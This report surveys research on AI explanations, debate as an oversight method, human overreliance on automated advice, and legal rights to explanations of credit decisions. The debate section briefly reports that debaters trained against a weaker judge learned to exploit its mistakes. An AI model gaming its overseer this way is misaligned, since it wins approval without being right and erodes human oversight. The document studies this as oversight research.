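*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates about a long text didn't help judges who couldn't read all of it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with language models as debaters, and found that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But Kenton and colleagues found that, without a hidden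 text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also notes that the advantage over a single adviser was smaller in fields such as maths, coding and logic. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

Newer studies are more encouraging for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly after a debate, and all five kinds of judge, human and machine, did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

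In experiments with 507 people, Carro and colleagues used topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each person judging alone read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups took a weighted vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

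This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues deliberately had about half the judges start with a false view of the topic, which made the task harder than usual. They also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference wasn't significant, so it's doubtful whether people learned anything they could use elsewhere.

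When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and other work in which debaters trained against a weaker model learned to exploit its mistakes.

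A debate doesn't explain how a system reached its recommendation. The debaters argue for the sides they are given, so their arguments may have nothing to do with what produced the output. Two models debating a loan application could help a loan officer decide whether the applicant is likely to repay, but their debate wouldn't show why the scoring system refused her unless they ran that system.

### Informing or persuading

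A dialogue that informs people should make them accept more right answers without also making them accept more wrong ones. Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points, from 61% to 76%, but also raised acceptance of flawed answers by 13 points. In the loan study, the button chat made people 25 points more likely to give up a wrong answer for right advice, but 34 points more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice. Both dialogues seem to have worked mainly by persuasion, even though neither was designed to persuade and the explanations in the loan study came from standard methods.

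Persuasion does less harm when someone is arguing the other side. This may be why more persuasive debaters helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments. If it is easier to argue well for a true answer, greater skill helps the honest side more. But when Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a debate, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to adopt one. In more diverse panels, they were more likely to adopt a right answer than to give one up.

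The argumentative exchanges are also designed so that each side picks arguments to persuade the other. This is probably harmless for a film, but if a lender's system chose arguments by their effect on the applicant, the most effective one might be the one she was least able to check. TalkToModel is safer in this respect because the user chooses the question and the calculated answer may expose the system's faults, such as the cases it gets wrong. But it doesn't help users who don't know what to ask, and half of the people choosing hotels didn't ask anything extra.

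Walton's examination might help with overconfidence. After explaining the refusal, the lender's system could ask the applicant whether moving closer to work would improve her chances. If she said yes, the explanation would have failed, however satisfied she was with it, and the system could tell her that moving would lose her a point. None of the systems described here does this, and it would take more of her time. It would also test only whether a person understood the scorer, so a loan officer could pass and still follow a bad score.

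## Do explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones?

A loan officer who understands a scoring system perfectly still has to decide which of its scores to overrule. Designers have long hoped that explanations would help, since a bad recommendation ought to come with a bad reason that people could notice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the largest tests of this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

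Bansal and colleagues thought that earlier tests had been too easy to pass. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to accept the system's answers would have looked like a success. The researchers therefore chose tasks in which people and the system were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

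One study recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school entrance exam. The automated system was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Everyone who got help saw the system's recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an exam answer. Participants who judged reviews could not earn the bonus for high accuracy just by accepting every recommendation.

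The recommendations helped, but no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy further on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written it. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the system alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and the system's confidence in it were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

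Explaining the recommendation tended to make people more accurate when the system was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and exam questions when it was wrong. The averages hid this difference. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% even when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and so learned to rely on the system less.

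### Being able to check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommendation. Most explanations instead describe what influenced the system.

Two of their examples use the same kind of explanation, a highlighted passage. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The system answers Ulm and highlights the supporting words in a trusted article, so the reader can check the answer in seconds. In the second, the system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer is amazed by the special effects. The highlight may show exactly what the system relied on, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can find this out only by reading the whole review, which is the task the system was supposed to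 help with. Ease of checking may also be why *GRAPHIONALE*'s argument maps reduced overreliance on the system in verbal puzzles, where a reader could test each step against the clues.

Sometimes an explanation reveals an obvious fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that sound sensible. A recommendation can also be right even if the reason for it is wrong, so a user who notices a bad reason still has to work out the answer themselves.

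Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In the five tasks where they thought it did, people using the system did better than either the people or the system alone. This also happened in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three it happened without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were known, and five successes aren't many.

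### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, because they varied how hard it was to check the recommendation. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the recommendation if checking isn't worth it. If they're right, an explanation that takes as much effort to check as doing the task yourself shouldn't change whether people accept the recommendation.

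Five experiments with 731 people tested whether explanations help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Each participant looked at mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated system recommended one. Its accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a highlighted route to the recommended exit, and when the system was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, where finding the way out unaided was hard, it reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in medium mazes too, so their theory didn't predict how difficult a task must be before an explanation helps.

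Writing the same route out as "left, up, right" and so on helped no more than giving no explanation, and people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong recommendation. People also followed fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

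The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. With 100 credits at stake per maze, they gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions.

Together these experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking matters. But a maze is close to ideal for checking, because walls are easy to see and the explanation always showed the complete route. Even then, a user who sees the route pass through a wall learns only that this route fails, not which exit is correct. Fok and Weld also imagine a harder task, choosing which of three exits has the shortest route. They expect that showing the route to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because the user would need to compare it with the shortest route to each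 of the other exits.

A loan recommendation is even harder to judge, because nobody can check today whether an applicant will repay, and of two people with identical applications, one may repay and the other may not. The loan officer can only check the facts that went into the score. If the explanation mentions two missed payments, for example, she can look at the payment record and may find a letter in which the bank admits they were recorded by mistake.

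She needs a faithful explanation to do this. If the explanation gave an invented reason, such as a short time with the current employer, an officer would check the applicant's payslips and never find the bank's mistake. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since even an invented reason may let someone verify an answer. That is true of solving a maze or naming Einstein's birthplace, but not of the officer's decision.

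### Explanations and links in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers with supporting facts, and many also give links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. They asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, and the links led to real, relevant pages.

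| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more likely. As a result, without explanations or links, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while links made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often.

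Links without an explanation gave the highest accuracy here, but they might not with a more accurate chatbot. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with links alone would have been right 69% of the time, and those with links and an explanation 74%. The two formats would do equally well with a chatbot that was right about 57% of the time.

People opened the links in about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click.

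Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so the share is about half. People still followed these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Contradictions seem to help people catch mistakes, but with only three such explanations, the difference might be due to the questions.

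*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that links make an answer take less effort to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. The paper reviews 18 studies and reports that warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail seems more promising, and in one study it helped people find errors in three fields.

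Blanchard and colleagues also complain that nearly all the studies measured whether people followed the advice, but few measured whether they doubted it or tried to check it. This makes the results hard to act on. A well-placed warning might help people who never suspected a mistake, but people who checked and still missed it need better evidence.

### Passages, explanations and evidence

A reader who follows a link still has to find the relevant part of the page. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing people that part directly works better. Their 162 participants checked answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword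 search, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the explanations might look like a good way to save time. But people who saw them accepted far too many answers. The last row is an estimate from the other figures. Since 70% of the answers were right,

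wrong answers caught = (0.3 + accuracy − share accepted) ÷ 0.6

For the explanations, this gives (0.3 + 0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. Overall accuracy stayed high because most answers were right, and people who saw explanations accepted about 98% of those. People who saw passages caught the most mistakes but also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article.

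This was a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But they told participants that a second AI would check the answer and say whether it seemed correct. These participants also couldn't open the article. A model that tried to check the answers would probably have done less damage.

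When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with passages also scored lower than those with the full article, but the difference was not significant. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people see explanations and evidence together. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, one of which was that a windmill will never produce as much energy as it took to build. A system gave a verdict and a level of certainty for each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two documents were one click away on the same page.

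People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. These rates did not differ significantly between people who saw an explanation of the verdict, people who saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and people who saw neither. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. So explanations took the place of some reading, apparently without much harm to people's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

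The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped people, because every group had it. Asking for more research is also easier than committing to the opposite answer, which Kim and colleagues' participants had to do. Putting the documents on the page probably did make people much more likely to read them. But the documents didn't name their sources, and some people judged them by whether they contained statistics, which is a poor guide.

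### When people score better without judging better

The next experiment shows how a common measure of reliance can mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices in 16 used-car advertisements were reasonable or too high. A system based on GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each price and was right 75% of the time. One group saw this verdict, while the other also saw the system's conclusions from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group also got written explanations.

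Mishra and colleagues count a decision as appropriate reliance if the final answer is correct. By this measure, appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% for people who saw only the verdict to 66.9% for people who saw everything. The score has two parts:

score = 0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice overridden

verdict only: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%

everything: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%

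People who saw everything followed more of the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their score rose because the system was right three times as often as it was wrong. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%.

If the system had been right only half the time and people's behavior hadn't changed, the two groups would have scored 55.8% and 56.4%. If it had been right only a quarter of the time, the group that saw everything would have scored lower than the other group, at 45.9% against 49.8%.

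A better measure of judgment is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. People who saw only the verdict followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice, a gap of 11.6 points. The gap was almost the same, 12.8 points, for people who saw everything. Mishra and colleagues also conclude from their own figures that people agreed with the system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

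Showing separate verdicts for the photos and the specifications affected people mostly when the two verdicts agreed. Seeing them agree raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Seeing them disagree barely changed what people did. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

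Participants may have thought the two verdicts were independent opinions, but both came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. A screen that shows two recommendations to refuse a loan, one from a score based on income and the other from a score based on payment history, could mislead a loan officer in the same way.

Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with a system did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the system working alone. In another analysis they cite, help from a system improved performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

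Fok and Weld have a more basic objection to measuring reliance by results. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the system, that is a sensible choice even in the rare case when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld suggest calling reliance appropriate when people follow whichever they can expect to do better, themselves or the system, given what they know at the time. This is fairer to a loan officer whose applicant later loses a job that seemed secure, but it is harder to measure because researchers have to work out what the officer could reasonably have expected. Recording how often people follow right and wrong advice over many cases still seems useful, as long as nobody treats each wrong outcome as a failure of judgment.

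Those rates don't show what happens after someone rejects the advice. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, two people sort pictures into 1,000 categories with a system that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right, so they rely on it equally well. But alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so their results with the system are

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

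0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

An explanation might help someone reject a wrong recommendation without helping them find the right answer. Researchers therefore need to report how often people's final answers are correct, as well as how often people accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.

### Making people think first

If people accept wrong advice because checking takes effort, designers can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. This method, called *cognitive forcing*, may require people to make their own decision before they see the system's, or to wait before they see an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*, using decisions about nutrition.

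According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct recommendations less often. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Explanations tend to make people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, while forcing makes them more reluctant to follow either. Whether this reluctance helps depends on how accurate the system is. The people judging used cars already rejected the system's advice in 30.5% of cases, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those. If they had simply become more suspicious, they would probably have done worse.

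Having people decide before they see the recommendation isn't always enough either. It removed the harm done by the formula in one of the apartment experiments, but it didn't prevent overreliance in He and colleagues' loan study.

Forcing may work better when checking is easy. Fok and Weld suggest combining it with explanations that people can verify, since these reduce the effort required. For example, a lender could ask its officers to open the payment record before they confirm a refusal based on missed payments. That would take less time than reassessing the whole application.

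### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, who wrote *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, has proposed a more radical change called *evaluative AI*. The system would give evidence for and against each option but wouldn't recommend one, so users would have no recommendation to accept without thinking. A loan officer, for example, would see that the applicant's income supports approval and that the missed payments count against it, then weigh these facts herself.

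Bansal and colleagues tested something similar, though their system still made a recommendation. In some versions, it also highlighted the words that supported the opposite verdict. When the system was unsure, people agreed with it less if they saw both sides than if they saw only the reasons for its recommendation. In a pilot study, showing both sides did less damage when the system was wrong but was less helpful when it was right. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, even if the system showed both sides only when it was unsure.

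Debates, which helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, are closer to Miller's proposal because they give the reader a case for each answer and no verdict. Irons and colleagues also showed people passages as evidence without telling them whether the extracted answer was right. People who saw the passages caught about twice as many mistakes as people who saw a model's explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers. None of these experiments tested the proposal directly, but they suggest that it could reduce overreliance while making people reject some good answers.

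The system would still have to choose which evidence to show, and a one-sided selection could persuade people as effectively as a recommendation. Users would also have to do more work, and they may weigh the evidence worse than the system does. In the used-car experiment, every group would have done better on average by accepting all the system's verdicts, so hiding those verdicts might well have made people less accurate. Miller's proposal seems most promising when the user knows something the system doesn't, as when a viewer knows what mood she is in or a loan officer has the bank's letter.

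## What does a person need to be told to challenge a decision?

The loan officer can't consider the bank's letter unless the applicant sends it, and the applicant will send it only if she knows that missed payments counted against her. If the lender had told her only that her application didn't meet its standards, she would have had no reason to look for the letter.

An applicant who is refused a loan may want the lender to reconsider, or may accept the refusal and want to be approved next time. To be approved next time, she needs to know which changes would be enough, whether she can make them, and whether the lender is likely to use the same formula when she reapplies. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know what might be wrong with it.

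| What may be wrong | What she needs to know | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about her | The value the lender used and where it came from | Two missed payments, according to the credit register |
| The way the lender applied its rule | The rule and her result under it | A score of 1, with a pass mark of 3 |
| The rule itself | Which inputs count, in which direction and how much | Moving house costs people points |
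| Something the rule ignores | What the system never considers | A hospital stay when the payments were due |

She can't object to losing points for moving house, for example, if she doesn't know that the lender counts it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading European case on what a company must tell a person who wants to challenge an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, identified only as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that the details were a trade secret.

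Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. So the explanation was vague and apparently unfaithful. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled in her favour. But the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had told her nothing new since. CK then took the authorities to court.

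An expert consulted by the Vienna court said CK would need the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the explanation. With the loan scorer, for example, if the list included an applicant with the same three inputs but a score of 4, the lender's description of its formula would have to be wrong.

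CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a company's fully automated decision significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Academics had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and the Court held that it does. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The Court reasoned that people also have a right to contest such decisions, and that they can't fully use it without understanding why the decision was made.

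In this report's terms, the Court requires an explanation to be both faithful and comprehensible. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a description of every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The loan scorer's sum is simple enough that sending it with a sentence about the pass mark would probably satisfy the Court, but sending the weights of a neural network would not.

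For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The Court left the Vienna judges to decide whether that would be enough in CK's case.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and CK might never see the other people's scores. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. Austria had a general rule that denied access if it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

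This seems a sensible compromise, since the company doesn't judge its own claim to secrecy. But the person may have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation is faithful, and that can be slow. The Court answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

### Other rights in Europe

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but having an officer sign each refusal won't always exempt a lender. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A newer EU directive on consumer credit is broader because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Since 20 November 2026, applicants covered by it can ask for a clear explanation, put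 their side to a person and have the decision reviewed.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a similar right against organisations that use certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. It applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so an applicant could use it when an officer followed the score.

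The right's start date is less clear. *Article 86* was originally due to come into force on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from a Slovenian regulator. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, notes that the Act's general start date hasn't changed and that the amendment delays only particular obligations and systems. Depending on the reading, people have had the right since August 2026 or can't have it until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect.

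The EU requires much less explanation for recommendations of things to buy or watch. Under Article 27 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms must set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. They must say which criteria matter most and why, but they can use the same text for everyone. This might help a user adjust the settings, but it won't explain why a particular video appeared.

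### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards isn't enough. But under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The commentary also lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

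Colorado's broader law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated outputs that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services, even if a person makes the final decision. It excludes product recommendations. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out which kinds of data the system used and where they came from.

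The person can have false data corrected, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The last condition is meant to prevent overreliance, but it will be hard to enforce. In He and colleagues' loan study, people first made their own decisions, and many still followed the system's advice when it was wrong.

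The statute doesn't explicitly require companies to give their reasons, but the state's attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the day it takes effect. An August draft of those rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require companies to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason was an inference about the person, the company would have to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if a reason was a score, it would have to disclose the number. In one example, a tenant pays a higher deposit because a system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.

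Under the same draft, a company would be breaking the law if it couldn't accurately explain why its system influenced a decision. That could be a problem for a lender that relies on SHAP and gets different top reasons each time it runs the program.

The August draft would accept "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient statement of reasons, but even reasons this specific may not be enough to challenge a decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which summarises a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on a revised draft in October, explains that an applicant who hears that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If the employer says that it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or what it concluded from her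 short experience. Thornhill also wants companies to distinguish what produced the system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. For the loan, the applicant's inputs would explain the output, while the reason for acting on it would be the pass mark or an officer's reason for not making an exception.

Businesses object that the rules already ask for too much. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the October draft would still make companies name every source of personal data, including those that supplied a data broker. Crenshaw says high-volume companies may find this impossible and proposes that they name categories such as "public records" instead. Crenshaw also wants companies to be able to withhold scores, because people could use them to work out a model's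 logic.

Someone with an error on file needs to know which agency to write to, so naming only the category of source is little use to her. The cost of tracing data through several brokers is still a fair concern. An applicant also needs to see her score to know whether she missed the cutoff by two points or twenty.

Colorado also protects trade secrets more than the EU does. A company in Colorado can withhold them as long as it tells the person it is doing so, whereas a company in the EU has to show them to an authority or a court. Someone who gets a poor explanation can't sue under Colorado's new law. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that, until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation it can fix.

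California's rules for automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. In many cases the business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and only systems that substantially replace human judgment. A lender whose officers properly review every score would be outside California's rules, but Colorado's could still cover it.

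### Counterfactuals as a remedy

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the best-known case for counterfactuals as a legal remedy in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted an explanation to help the person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show what they could change to get a better result. A counterfactual can help with all three in one sentence. The applicant doesn't have to understand the lender's formula, and the lender doesn't have to publish it, which avoids much of the dispute about trade secrets.

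How much a counterfactual explanation helps an applicant challenge a decision depends on which counterfactual the lender picks. Suppose the letter says, "With €10,000 more income, you would have got the loan." This is true and gives her something to aim for. But if one of the missed payments on her record was the bank's mistake, the letter gives her no reason to look for it, and she may spend years working towards a raise she didn't need. "With one fewer missed payment, you would have got the loan" would have given her a reason to check her bank statements. A lender that uses only three inputs could easily give a counterfactual for each, but one that uses hundreds could not.

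A more basic objection is that a counterfactual shows how to meet the lender's criteria without showing whether those criteria are sound. An applicant who is told "With two more years at your address, you would have got the loan" learns what the lender rewards, but not whether people who move often are less likely to repay. A nurse who changes hospitals every year might be an excellent borrower, and she would have to turn down jobs to stay at one address.

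A counterfactual can sometimes expose a bad rule. The Vienna expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data about her. Nothing in the judgment suggests that her sex led to the refusal. But if Dun & Bradstreet had told her that a man with otherwise identical details would have passed, she would have had a strong reason to complain, even though the information would have been useless as advice.

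The two purposes therefore call for different counterfactuals. A program designed to find helpful advice will leave out age and sex because nobody can act on them, so it will omit some of the best grounds for a challenge. A lender could give one counterfactual that the applicant can act on and separately list every personal characteristic that, if different, would have changed the result, but it would have little reason to do so unless the law required it.

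### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

In several 2026 papers described by SmarterArticles, researchers question whether technical explanations can do what the law expects of them. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found in a systematic review that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. In another paper, three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular methods can't show people whether a decision about them was wrong.

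The loan scorer shows why this could be so. Our applicant's score is 1 whether she would have repaid the loan or defaulted. The attributions and counterfactuals are also the same either way, because the methods calculate them from the formula, her application and perhaps data about other applicants, none of which depends on what she would have done. No explanation calculated from these alone can distinguish a mistaken refusal from a correct one, even if it includes the whole formula.

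To judge whether the rule is any good, someone has to compare scores with what borrowers later did. The applicant can't do that, and even the lender knows how things turned out only for the people it approved. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* leaves this job to developers and authorities, which seems right. But a person deciding whether to appeal would benefit from knowing how often the system is wrong about people like her. Colorado's August draft would let companies add statistics about other people's scores, but it doesn't require a notice to include an error rate.

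The argument is weaker for other kinds of mistake. If "wrong" means that the lender used a false fact, an explanation can help a lot, because the applicant may know something that the system doesn't. Neither the explanation "You missed two payments" nor a bank letter confirming those payments is enough to show that the refusal was wrong, but the two together are. SmarterArticles also reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That seems too harsh for clerical errors, which attributions and counterfactuals can help people find, but it is closer to the truth when the data are correct and the person suspects that the rule is unfair.

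### Explanations and the decision to appeal

An explanation could also talk someone out of a challenge. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a ruling against them. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on a scale of 1 to 7:

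| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations raise trust by making the process seem fairer. Feeling respected by the court mattered most, accounting for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations help people feel that the court takes their concerns seriously.

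This may well be good for people whose appeals would have failed, because it saves them time and money. But the reported results don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones, so they can't show whether the explanations mainly discouraged appeals against correct rulings. Suppose 100 people lose in court, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal. If an explanation cuts the appeal rate to 40% in both groups, eight people avoid a hopeless appeal, but two give up one they might have won, and those two could lose far more than the eight gain.

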